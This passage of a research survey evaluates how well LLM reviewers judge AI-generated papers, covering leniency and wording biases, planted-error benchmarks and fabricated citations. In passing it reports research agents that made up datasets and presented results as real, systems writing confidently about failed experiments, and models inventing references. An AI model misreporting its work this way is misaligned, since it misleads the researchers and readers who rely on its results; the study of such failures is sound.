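A bigger problem in the code was that about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set, so the paper's accuracy figures may be unreliable. Neither of the two workshop reviews that Yamada and colleagues reproduce mentions the overlap.

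The Automated Reviewer rated all three papers below the bar for a main conference, as did the researchers. After the researchers adapted its prompt to a workshop, it rated one paper above the bar, the same one the workshop's reviewers had favored. This agreement is encouraging, but picking one of the three papers at random would have a one-in-three chance of producing the same match.

### Does agreement on human-written papers carry over?

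Three papers are too few to validate a reviewer, so the AI Scientist's larger claims depend on the inference that, because the Automated Reviewer agrees with humans about human-written papers, its scores also measure the quality of AI-generated ones. *AI-Researcher* (2025), which describes another research system, makes a similar argument. That system's review agent identified the accepted paper in 66% to 91% of 32 pairs of ICLR papers, depending on the model.

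This inference can fail even if the reviewer itself doesn't change. Suppose its score depends on a paper's scientific quality $q$ and its polish $s$, each with a standard deviation of 1:

$$m = 0.3\,q + 0.7\,s$$

Among human-written papers, quality and polish usually go together because careful researchers tend to write carefully. If the two correlate at 0.7, this reviewer's scores correlate with quality at about 0.85, even though it mostly rewards polish. If an AI system writes equally well whether or not its experiments worked, so that quality and polish are unrelated, the correlation between the reviewer's scores and quality drops to 0.39.

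This problem would be hard to detect by testing on human-written papers alone. The test needs papers whose polish does not match their quality, and many AI-generated papers may fit that description. The FARS reviewers rated presentation well above contribution, and some of the papers they read had results or methods that contradicted their own code.

The comparisons so far suggest that LLM reviewers agree with experts more on how papers rank than on the scores themselves. LLM reviewers can distinguish crude AI-generated papers from better ones, and there is some evidence from the conference on AI Scientists that they can predict expert decisions. But none of the studies that found large gaps between LLM and expert scores reports how the two correlate across individual AI-generated papers. Until someone measures this for a particular research system, it is unknown whether a score cutoff chosen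 on ICLR papers works for that system's papers.

### Do newer models write better papers?

Yamada and colleagues report that the AI Scientist's papers get better as the models behind it improve. They had 11 models write papers and found that the Automated Reviewer's scores rose with the models' release dates (p < 0.00001). Each model's average came from only three or six papers based on three ideas.

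The low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the increase in scores, but better prose alone could raise them. Newer models probably run better experiments, since they are better at coding, but the Automated Reviewer's scores can't show how much of the increase comes from better experiments.

The researchers' own reading gives the result some support. They inspected papers by four models from 2024 and thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were the best and GPT-4o's second best. The Automated Reviewer also gave Claude's papers the highest average score on all three topics, but it scored DeepSeek Coder's slightly above GPT-4o's on two of them.

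*Agent Laboratory* had formal human scores for three models, and its results point the other way:

| Model that wrote the papers | Human score | Automated score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| o1-mini | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| o1-preview | 4.0 | 5.9 |

The two rankings are exactly reversed. With only about ten human reviews per model, these differences could easily be due to chance, so they don't prove that the automated reviewer preferred worse papers, but they give no reason to trust it to detect small improvements.

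The AI Scientist's other main trend, that papers improve when the system can run more experiments, is also based on the Automated Reviewer's scores. Yamada and colleagues generated six papers at each level of computation and reviewed each paper five times, then calculated the error bars as if the 30 reviews were independent samples. But repeated reviews of one paper mostly measure the same thing. If the five reviews of each paper always agreed, the correct error bars would be about 2.2 times as wide.

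Experts could test the claim about newer models directly by scoring papers from an older and a newer model without knowing which model wrote each one. If their ratings varied as much as the FARS reviewers' did, they would need about 50 papers per model, with one review each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point improvement.

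## Whether LLM reviewers favor LLM-written text

Agent Laboratory's automated reviewer scored the system's papers 2.3 points higher than PhD students did, and SAR scored FARS papers 1.8 points higher than human reviewers did. One explanation is that language models favor text written by language models. But gaps like these can also appear when a reviewer scores LLM-written and human-written text the same way.

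### Four possible causes

An LLM reviewer may prefer a prose style that AI systems often use. It may prefer text from its own model family, in which case a Claude reviewer would overrate papers by Claude but not those by Gemini. It may be lenient toward all weak papers, and AI systems may write a lot of them. Or the AI-generated papers may be better than people think.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would reveal it |
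|---|---|
| Prose style | Two versions of one paper with the same content |
| Own model family | Papers by several model families, each scored by reviewers from all of them |
| Leniency toward weak papers | Human-written papers of the same quality |
| Better papers | Scores from experts who don't know who wrote the papers |

Leniency is easy to mistake for favoritism. Suppose human scores equal a paper's quality $q$, and an LLM reviewer gives the score

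$$m = a + b\,q + c\,s + d\,f$$

where $s$ measures how closely the prose matches the reviewer's preferred style, and $f$ is 1 if the reviewer's own model family wrote the paper and 0 otherwise. Let $\Delta$ stand for the average among AI-generated papers minus the average among human-written ones. The reviewer then overrates AI-generated papers by more than human-written ones, and the extra amount is

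$$\Delta(m-q) = (b-1)\,\Delta q + c\,\Delta s + d\,\Delta f$$

A reviewer that is lenient toward weak papers has a $b$ below 1. If $b$ is 0.7 and the AI-generated papers are two points worse than the others, the reviewer overrates them by 0.6 points more than the others, even if $c$ and $d$ are zero.

Leniency can't reverse the order, though, because worse papers still get lower scores on average as long as $b$ is positive. If an LLM reviewer consistently scores worse papers above better ones, it must be responding to something other than quality.

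### How much leniency explains

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for favoritism in more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text came from a language model, and called a text LLM-assisted if the estimate was above 15%. Most of the LLM-assisted papers presumably had human authors who got help with the writing, and the human reviewers could choose their own scores.

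| Average rating, ICLR 2024–2025 | Other reviews | LLM-assisted reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other papers | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| LLM-assisted papers | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

LLM-assisted reviews gave higher scores to both groups of papers, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for LLM-assisted papers. Adjusting for subject area barely changed this.

However, the LLM-assisted papers were also weaker, by almost a point according to the other reviews. Data on accepted papers allow a rough estimate of how much leniency toward weaker papers contributed. Among accepted papers without LLM assistance, the other reviews averaged 6.47, and LLM-assisted reviews were 0.06 points lower. A straight line through that point and the +0.25 at 5.12 predicts that LLM-assisted reviews would be 0.47 points higher for papers rated 4.15. By this estimate, leniency toward weaker papers would account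 for 0.22 (0.47 minus 0.25) of the 0.38 points.

Sharma and colleagues then compared the two kinds of reviews within the same paper, for the 10,945 papers that had both. The extra generosity toward LLM-assisted papers fell to 0.096 points (p = 0.058). This still doesn't remove the effect of leniency, because a lenient reviewer's bonus is larger for a weak paper than for a strong one. So they also sorted the papers by quality, using the rating from one human review that they left out of the comparison:

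| Rating in the left-out review | LLM-assisted papers | Extra generosity toward them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or lower | 173 | +0.04 |
| 5 | 66 | +0.08 |
| 6 | 65 | −0.09 |
| 8 or higher | 29 | +0.37 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Their average, weighted by the number of LLM-assisted papers, is 0.05 points. Given the usual spread of ICLR scores, an average based on 333 papers could be off by about 0.2 points in either direction. Most of the apparent favoritism therefore disappears, but a small preference could remain.

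By contrast, when Sharma and colleagues compared scores across different papers in each quality band, they found significant extra generosity, about 0.5 points, toward LLM-assisted papers of middling quality. But one review is a noisy measure of quality, so papers in the same band aren't equally good. In the lowest band, human reviewers rated LLM-assisted papers about a point below the rest. Comparing reviews of the same paper avoids much of this problem, so that result deserves more weight.

 

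Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o write reviews by itself. At ICLR 2025, it scored LLM-assisted papers 2.25 points higher than human reviewers did, and other papers 1.62 points higher. This 0.63-point difference need not reflect favoritism, because GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, while human reviewers score LLM-assisted papers about a point lower than others. A program that gave every paper a 6.5 would show an even larger difference, about one point. Among accepted papers at ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, the difference was within 0.04 points of zero.

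*Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) found that most of the models it tested misjudged papers with low human scores but judged strong papers reasonably well, which also fits the leniency explanation.

### When LLM-written papers score higher outright

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, used a simulation to study papers that an AI system wrote from start to finish, a very different case from light LLM assistance. They took 100 ICLR submissions, ten on each of ten topics, and had DeepSeek models write a new paper from the keywords of each one. The system searched the literature, chose an idea and designed experiments, but it predicted the results instead of running the experiments. The researchers capped each predicted improvement at the size of the improvement in the matching human paper, so that the DeepSeek papers couldn't gain an advantage by inventing larger improvements.

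Three models then reviewed all the papers. Each model played every role in a simulated conference (reviewers, authors and area chair), and papers with an average score of at least 6 counted as accepted.

| Reviewer | Human papers | DeepSeek papers | Human paper scored higher | DeepSeek paper scored higher | Accepted, human / DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 19% | 47% | 47% / 56% |
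| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 19% | 42% | 49% / 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 29% | 43% | 47% / 71% |

The differences in average score are small, but the acceptance rates differ by up to 24 percentage points because many papers were close to the cutoff. The human papers' real ICLR scores averaged about 5.4, so the models' scores weren't especially high overall.

Since leniency can't explain why the DeepSeek papers scored higher, either they were better or the reviewers were responding to something other than quality. To find out which, Li and colleagues asked 13 people with graduate training in computer science to compare 15 of the pairs without knowing who wrote each paper. The participants preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgments and the DeepSeek paper in 10, with three ties.

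This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Li and colleagues chose the pairs in which the LLM reviewers had favored the DeepSeek paper most, by about 0.8 points on average. The reviewers' errors were probably largest in those pairs. Also, if people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 10 would occur about a quarter of the time. The LLM scores implied that the DeepSeek papers in those pairs were much better, and the human judgments make that unlikely. But they don't show whether people would prefer the human papers across all 100 pairs.

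The annotators also judged only the text. Nobody had run the experiments in the DeepSeek papers, so the results were not evidence, however well the papers read. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* that LLM reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers in the BadScientist tests.

The DeepSeek papers had shorter sentences and paragraphs than the human papers, and 43% of their words were distinct, compared with 26% in the human papers. Some of that vocabulary difference arises because the DeepSeek papers were shorter, and shorter texts repeat fewer words. The two groups also differed in their ideas and results, so the comparison can't show that style raised the DeepSeek papers' scores.

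### The same research in different words

Comparing versions of the same paper avoids this problem. Rewriting papers without adding results raised LLM scores by 0.45 points in a test by Baumann and colleagues and by 0.25 points in one by Li and colleagues. These tests show that wording affects scores, but not which aspect of the wording is responsible.

To test two aspects of wording separately, Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of their 504 ICLR 2026 papers in four ways: with wording typical of native English writers, with wording typical of non-native writers, with confident wording, and with hedged wording. They told it to leave the scientific content unchanged and keep the English grammatical. Six models then reviewed each version without seeing the other versions.

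Native and non-native wording got nearly the same scores, and no model had a significant preference. When the researchers told three of the models to put substantial weight on style, all three clearly preferred the native versions, so the test was able to detect a preference.

Confidence made much more difference:

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Average scores, confident / hedged |
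|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6 / 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6 / 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7 / 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2 / 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0 / 7.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1 / 5.3 |

With a cutoff of 4.5, Claude accepted the confident version and rejected the hedged one for 21% of the papers, and did the opposite for 2.8%. Scores vary between runs, so some reversals would happen by chance, but chance would produce about as many in each direction.

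Most of the effect seems to be a penalty for hedging rather than a reward for confidence. The hedged versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. Adding hedges to the confident versions also lowered the scores given by all three models tested, while removing emphatic words had a smaller effect.

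Macharla Vasu and colleagues treat this as a bias, since the research was the same. That may be slightly unfair, because careful authors hedge when their evidence is weak, and a reviewer can reasonably take hedging as a sign of weak evidence. Human reviewers might react the same way, but the experiment didn't include any. Hedging is a less useful sign in AI-generated papers, because a system can write confidently about an experiment that failed.

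The same model wrote all the rewritten versions, so the differences between them come from the wording, and the experiment also doesn't measure a preference for AI authorship. The preference for less hedging would benefit AI-generated papers only if they hedge less than human-written ones.

LLM reviewers may also prefer positive subject matter. Li and colleagues paired human-written papers about the failures, risks or limitations of models with papers that proposed new methods and had the same human scores. All three LLM reviewers scored the papers about limitations lower, by 0.31 to 0.48 points. If this extends to negative results, a research system that honestly reports that its idea failed would be at a disadvantage.

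### Preference for the reviewer's own model family

To test for a family preference, researchers need papers and reviewers from at least two families. With $m_{rw}$ for the average score that reviewers from family $r$ give to papers by family $w$, the average preference of families $A$ and $B$ for their own papers is

$$F = \tfrac12\left[(m_{AA}-m_{AB})-(m_{BA}-m_{BB})\right]$$

If $A$ writes better papers, both reviewers should score them higher, so the difference in quality cancels out. A reviewer's tendency to give high scores also cancels out, which matters because some models score all papers highly. For example, Gemini's high scores at Agents4Science resemble its scores for human-written papers.

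*LLM-REVal* comes closest to testing whether LLM reviewers favor their own model family, but it compares DeepSeek's papers with human-written ones instead of a second model family's. DeepSeek's reviewer favored the DeepSeek papers by 0.17 points, while the other two reviewers favored them by an average of 0.24. DeepSeek's reviewer therefore showed no sign of favoring its own family more than the other reviewers did, although 100 pairs and one model family can't rule out a small effect.

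In an experiment by Laurito and colleagues (2025), however, GPT-4 chose LLM-written scientific abstracts over human-written ones in 77% of cases, according to the newsletter *AI Research Briefs*.

Choosing between two abstracts is much simpler than reviewing a whole paper, and the preference has at least two possible explanations. GPT-4 may favor text from its own model family, or it may use the same standards to write abstracts and to judge them. In the second case, it would also favor another model's abstracts that met those standards, and using a reviewer from a different company wouldn't solve the problem. Style alone may not explain the preference, since King and Worthington's AI reviews kept their advantage after the human reviews had been rewritten in the same style.

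### Which explanations fit best

The best-supported explanation for why LLM reviewers rate AI-generated papers higher than experts do is that they are lenient toward weak papers. This leniency accounts for most of the apparent favoritism at ICLR and is consistent with SAR's compressed scores. LLM reviewers do have preferences about wording, but these changed average scores by less than a point in these tests, so they are unlikely to explain a gap of about two points on their own. There is only weak evidence that LLM reviewers favor papers written by models from their own family when reviewing whole papers, and little reason to think the AI-generated papers are better than experts realize.

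A preference for confident wording is a smaller effect than leniency, but it can do more damage in some uses. When a system chooses among its own drafts, for example, this preference can change which one it picks, while leniency does little harm.

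## Tests with errors planted in papers

Wording can change an LLM reviewer's score, but whether the reviewer notices errors in a paper matters more. Comparisons with human scores can't show this, since a low score may reflect an error, a dull topic or a harsh reviewer. In a planted-error test, researchers add a known mistake to a real paper, then check whether the reviewer points it out.

People's ratings of reviews are a poor substitute for tests with planted errors. The 2025 NeurIPS tutorial *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* describes an experiment in which researchers padded reviews with text that added no information. The padded reviews averaged 4.29 out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the originals.

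*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) notes that expert reviewers in controlled studies have also missed major errors and recommended accepting the flawed papers. The larger tests below measured only models, so they don't show whether people would miss fewer errors.

### How the most detailed test works

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used 15 astrophysics preprints posted on one day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints posted on one day in July. All were posted after the models' training data ended.

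The researchers made four copies of each paper. They left one unchanged and put four errors into each of the others: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one general error, such as a contradiction between two sections. Across the three altered copies, each type appeared once at each of three severities, for 12 errors per paper. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so the total was 357 rather than 360. A language model proposed each edit, and a program checked that the edit changed exactly one passage.

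The numerical errors illustrate the three severities. In a subtle one, an abstract gave the upper end of a ratio as 0.35 while the body still gave 0.34. In a clear one, a paper claimed a 200-fold speedup from 13 hours to 6 minutes, but a 200-fold speedup would take about 4 minutes. In a blatant one, a paper classified 40% of its models as physically impossible and "the remaining 75%" as acceptable.

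Three models from different companies then compared each review with the answer key and voted on whether it had identified each error. All three agreed 93.5% of the time. One of the researchers also made 132 of these decisions without seeing the votes, all about a single paper. The researcher agreed with the panel on 127. In the other five, the panel had credited a reviewer with finding an error that the researcher thought it had missed. The detection rate on that paper was 34.8% according to the panel and 31.1% according to the researcher, so the rates below may be slightly too high.

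The unchanged copies measure false alarms. Without them, a reviewer that objected to every equation would get a perfect score on mathematics.

### What twelve reviewers found

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed the papers twice, once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with 978 lines of instructions. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.7, also reviewed them with each prompt, and it could run programs and download papers.

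Three of the other reviewers were public tools: SAR, OpenReviewer and the PaperAudit-Bench detector, which is based on a model with 14 billion parameters. The last was Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves. It combines several models with separate checks for mathematics, numbers and citations, and the 978 lines come from its instructions.

The table gives the percentage of errors found, first in astrophysics and then in machine learning. For the three models and Claude Code, it gives the results with the long instructions.

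| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
| Claude Code | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 / 27 | 58 / 58 | 45 / 62 | 36 / 58 | 37 / 51 |
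| SAR (astrophysics only) | 9 | 53 | 50 | 51 | 41 |
| PaperAudit-Bench detector | 0 / 0 | 7 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 4 | 2 / 3 |
| OpenReviewer | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 4 | 1 / 2 |

GPT-5.5 found 61.3% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and 81.1% in the machine learning papers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 37.3% and 51.1% with the same instructions. The gap was much larger with the one-sentence request. GPT-5.5 found 60.5% and 63.9%, while Gemini found 11.9% and 11.1%, including only one of the 42 mathematical errors in the astrophysics papers.

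Gemini missed errors partly because its prompt hadn't asked it to look for them. Zubeldia and colleagues also tried a 471-word prompt that named the four types of error and gave brief examples. On machine learning papers, this raised Gemini's detection rate to 48.9%, nearly as high as with the long instructions, but on astrophysics papers the rate reached only 20.9%. An LLM reviewer that fills in a conference form, as the Automated Reviewer does, gets a general request, so it may miss errors that the same model could find if asked to look for them.

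The two small fine-tuned models found less than 3% of the errors. OpenReviewer learned by imitating human reviews, which seldom mention a wrong sign in an equation. Small size alone may not explain its failure, since Ryu and colleagues' PaperCritic, with only 4 billion parameters, did well on ICLR papers. But PaperCritic wasn't among the twelve reviewers tested, so its ability to find planted errors is unknown.

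More severe errors weren't always easier to find. Among general errors in machine learning, the capable reviewers found 71% of the subtle ones, 45% of the clear ones and 81% of the blatant ones. Most of the subtle errors were easy to spot, such as typos. The clear ones included methods that didn't match the results and claims about evidence that isn't in the paper. One edit justified a choice of data by citing "visibly degraded phase stability in our preliminary checks," although the paper reports no such checks. An AI system could easily write a sentence like that, so the 45% rate for clear errors is more worrying than the overall rates.

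### False alarms

For most reviewers, fewer than 10% of the objections to the unchanged copies were clearly false. Skepthical's rates were 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning, while GPT-5.5 with the long instructions had rates of 3.4% and 13.0%. Gemini had the highest rate of any frontier model in the main comparison, at 22.7% in machine learning.

These are shares of objections, not of papers. GPT-5.5 raised 69 objections to the 15 unchanged machine-learning papers. Nine of the objections were clearly false, which is less than one per paper, and an author can easily dismiss that many. But it also raised four objections per paper that the judges considered right or debatable. A screening program that rejected every paper with an objection would therefore reject almost everything, including papers with only small faults. A reviewer must also judge how serious the errors are,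 which LLMs seem to do badly.

Objections to mathematics were the least reliable. Across the frontier systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, and these false objections made up half of all false alarms. However, Zubeldia and colleagues checked the objections with Skepthical's own mathematics module. In Skepthical's astrophysics reviews, that module had identified only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors the whole system found. Some of the objections counted as false may therefore have been right.

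An unchanged paper can also contain errors of its own. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested a model that audits research files. Some of the model's apparent false alarms pointed to real defects that Dong had accidentally introduced when preparing the "clean" files.

The instructions affect false alarms as well as detection. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 found more errors with the 471-word prompt than with the long instructions (68.9% against 61.3%), but its false-positive rate was also higher (17.1% against 3.4%). The shorter prompt would suit a person who can check every objection, but the longer one might be better for an AI research system that revises its papers automatically.

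### What code and cited papers added

Claude Code and a single call to Claude Opus 4.7 used the same model and instructions, so comparing them shows the effect of tools. In astrophysics, tools raised detection of errors in numbers from 79% to 91% and of errors in mathematics from 55% to 71%. Claude Code wrote Python scripts to redo calculations in the papers. In machine learning, tools made no significant difference. The typical paper had five displayed equations, compared with 12 in astrophysics, so there was less to calculate.

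Tools also did not help unless the instructions prompted the model to use them. With the one-sentence request, Claude Code wrote no scripts and found fewer errors than the model without tools (29% compared with 37% in astrophysics).

Skepthical's largest advantage came from reading the cited papers. It downloads them and asks a model whether they support the manuscript's claims about them. Claude Code could also have downloaded the papers but never did. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 47% of the citation errors, while no other reviewer in the table found more than 27%.

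In machine learning, retrieval gave no advantage. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each found 58% of the citation errors from memory, while Skepthical found 53% with retrieval. This is partly because more of the errors were obvious to anyone who knew the field, such as crediting a famous method to the wrong paper (14 of 45, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics). But the models also found more of the errors that should have required reading the source than they did in astrophysics, so their knowledge of the machine-learning literature seems to be better.

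Retrieval would presumably help more with obscure or very recent work. Skepthical selects at most 13 claims per paper to check, and most of the citation errors it missed were in claims it hadn't selected. The citation errors all involved real works, so the test doesn't measure how well reviewers spot references to works that don't exist.

Skepthical's overall advantage is smaller than it looks in the table. In astrophysics it beat GPT-5.5 with the long instructions by 9.3 percentage points, but it beat GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt by only 1.7 points, which is not statistically significant. It also costs $2.41 and takes 24 minutes per paper, while a single model with the long instructions costs about 55 cents and takes two minutes. The better argument for Skepthical is that it catches a large share of the errors while raising few false alarms.

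Combining different methods looks more promising than combining similar reviews. In astrophysics, whether Skepthical found a given citation error was almost unrelated to whether Claude Code found it (correlation 0.04). If the two were fully independent, together they would find

$$1-(1-0.467)(1-0.267)=61\%$$

of the citation errors. By contrast, the eight models in Wei and colleagues' committee often made the same mistakes.

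### Errors that undermine a paper's main claim

Many of these errors would be easy to fix without affecting a paper's conclusions. For the FLAWS benchmark, Xi and colleagues instead planted errors meant to invalidate a key claim. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro list the main claims of papers accepted at ICML 2025, then rewrite one or more passages so that a claim no longer held. The benchmark has 713 altered papers. A reviewer can name up to ten suspicious passages per paper and succeeds if one of them contains the error.

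GPT-5 scored highest of five models from 2025, at 39.1%. Its top suggestion was right 9.0% of the time, so a person would often have to read several wrong suggestions before reaching the right one.

These rates are low partly by design. After planting an error, Xi and colleagues asked the same model to find it and discarded the error if the model found it. GPT-5 found 726 (53%) of the 1,358 errors it had planted that had passed the earlier filters. FLAWS contains only the remaining errors, so the 39.1% describes performance on unusually hard errors. It isn't comparable with GPT-5.5's 81.1% on the machine-learning papers in Zubeldia and colleagues' test, so the difference doesn't measure progress.

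An error should also affect a reviewer's verdict. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested this on 133 accepted papers. They treated a paper as a chain in which results support conclusions and conclusions support a finding, and had a model break one link. The model might present a correlation as a cause, add a result that no experiment had produced, or weaken a result so that it no longer supported the conclusion. For comparison, they made harmless changes to the same papers, such as switching between American and British spelling.

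They then measured how much each kind of edit changed the review's score, its share of positive statements and its number of comments about soundness. If $\Delta_{\text{flaw}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{harmless}}$ are the average changes and $\sigma_{\text{harmless}}$ is the standard deviation of the changes after harmless edits, the reviewer's sensitivity to flaws is

$$z=\frac{\lvert \Delta_{\text{flaw}}-\Delta_{\text{harmless}}\rvert}{\sigma_{\text{harmless}}}$$

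averaged over the three measures. The best system scored 0.13, and none reacted significantly more to flaws than to harmless edits. A simulated reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered its score got 1.70, so the test could have detected a reviewer that noticed. Some of the edits may have been too mild, though. The people who checked them judged that 90% damaged the paper's soundness, but they often disagreed about individual cases.

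The systems ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. Newer models mention many planted errors. But Zubeldia and colleagues didn't measure scores, so a model might point out a fatal error and still recommend acceptance.

Flawed reasoning also remains hard for some newer review tools to detect. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), Reviewer3 found 10.0% of planted reasoning errors. Another tool, OpenAIReview, keeps a running summary as it reads. It found 10 to 18 percentage points more of the errors in claims, reasoning and experiments than a single prompt did, but hardly any more of the wrong mathematical symbols (47.3% against 45.8%). Presumably the summary helps when the evidence for an error is spread across several pages, but isn't needed to spot a wrong symbol.

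### Errors that authors made themselves

Planted errors might be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. Their benchmark, SPOT, contains 91 errors from 83 papers, which the papers' authors had admitted in a correction, a retraction or a public reply. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its objections matched an error on the list.

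The precision figure probably makes o3 look worse than it was. Son and colleagues counted every objection that wasn't on their list as false, because they thought models were very unlikely to find real errors that a paper's authors hadn't acknowledged. Recall depended heavily on the kind of error. In four attempts per paper, o3 found none of the 27 errors involving duplicated or manipulated images, but it found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs at least once.

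*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on SPOT's 29 equation and proof errors in mathematics and computer science, and the model found more than half of them. This result can't be compared directly with the earlier 21.1%, because the newer test left out the images and used a grader that accepts mathematically equivalent descriptions of an error.

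With detailed instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 45% and 62% of the planted mathematical errors in the two fields Zubeldia and colleagues studied, roughly the same as its rate on errors that authors had made themselves. This suggests that planted mathematical errors are a reasonable stand-in for natural ones, but with only 29 natural errors, the comparison could miss a fairly large difference.

### Errors that leave no contradiction

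All of these tests favor errors that a reader can see in the manuscript. Son and colleagues removed cases that required outside data or code to detect. Xi and colleagues asked for errors detectable from the text alone, and Zubeldia and colleagues planted objective errors in specific passages. A benchmark needs errors that can be found, so the detection rates don't apply to errors that can't be seen in the manuscript. If a reviewer finds 80% of visible errors and only half of a research system's errors are visible, the reviewer will find at most 40% of the system's errors from the paper alone.

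Zubeldia and colleagues' edits also tend to contradict other parts of the paper, since they change one passage and leave the rest as it was. An AI research system is more likely to repeat an error throughout. If an experiment fails and leaves a wrong number in a results file, the system may copy that number into the table, the discussion and the abstract, so the paper is consistent. According to the NeurIPS tutorial, tests of Agent Laboratory and a version of the AI Scientist found that both had made up datasets and reported the results as if they came from the original ones. A reviewer can't discover that by comparing sections of the paper.

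Dong tested whether errors can be caught when they are consistent across a research report, its results file and the log of the run. A program that traced every number to its source flagged all 49 reports that contained an inconsistency, but none of the 25 whose results were wrong in the same way in all three places. A language model flagged 23 of those 25, and its reason was sound in 21 cases.

A model can therefore sometimes detect consistent errors, but Dong's auditor worked from the research files rather than from a finished paper alone. A reviewer with only the paper would have to notice that a result was implausible, for example because a simple method had beaten much stronger ones by a wide margin, and many wrong results are plausible.

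A better test for AI-generated papers would be to plant the error in the code or data, rerun the experiment and have an AI system write the paper from the results. The researchers would still know what was wrong, but the paper would be as consistent as one based on a real mistake.

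## Fabricated citations

Finding a failed experiment usually requires access to the code or logs, but anyone can look up a reference. The citation errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted all involved real works. AI systems also cite works that don't exist, and so do people who write with AI.

### What counts as fabricated

A fabricated citation is a reference to a work that does not exist. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists an accepted paper's reference to "Maskgpt", whose identifier on arXiv, the preprint server, ends in "XXXX". A reference can also get the details of a real work wrong. Another accepted paper credited a real article about web agents to "John Doe and Jane Smith". An unsupported citation has the right details, but the cited work doesn't say what the paper claims.

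It isn't always clear whether a citation refers to a nonexistent work or to a real work with wrong details. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) describes "chimeric" references, which combine parts of real ones. One gives the correct arXiv identifier of a real paper, Self-Refine, but lists invented authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title. No paper with that title and those authors exists, but the identifier leads to a real paper on the right subject. Studies classify such references differently, so their fabrication rates aren't directly comparable.

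### How AI research systems produce them

A language model that writes a reference from memory produces plausible text whether or not it has memorized the details. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reviews studies in which models fabricated 18% to 95% of references, depending on the model and the prompt. When models cited real works, they got titles right most often and DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers assign, least often. They were also more accurate about frequently cited works. A model may therefore cite a famous paper correctly, give a lesser-known one the wrong authors, and invent a paper on a subject where it has memorized none.

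Citations can also contain wrong details when an author has a particular work in mind. *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the conference's board, which suggested that authors might have given a model a partial description of a work and asked for a formatted reference. One NeurIPS paper's authors later supplied the reference they had intended, which had the same first author but a different title.

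Searching a database prevents most fabricated citations, but a system can still cite a real paper for a claim that the paper doesn't support. The system may read only the abstract, or it may describe the paper accurately in its notes and then overstate the finding when it rewrites the text.

### Why a reviewer can't rely on memory

An LLM reviewer with only the manuscript has to check references from memory, and it has the same kind of memory as the model that wrote the manuscript. A reference it doesn't recognize may be fabricated, obscure, or newer than its training data. A fabricated reference can seem familiar because its title, authors and venue fit together, which is probably why another model produced it. Small errors in a year or an author list are hard to notice without a record to compare them with. To judge whether a source supports a claim, the reviewer has to remember in detail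 what the source says.

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models on two sets of references. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 valid references in the first set but 48% of the 2,889 in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged 94% in the first and 26% in the second. The researchers found that such models don't reliably search even when told to, so these results may come from a mixture of memory and search. A model's false-alarm rate on one set did not predict its rate on the other.

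### Rates in AI-generated papers

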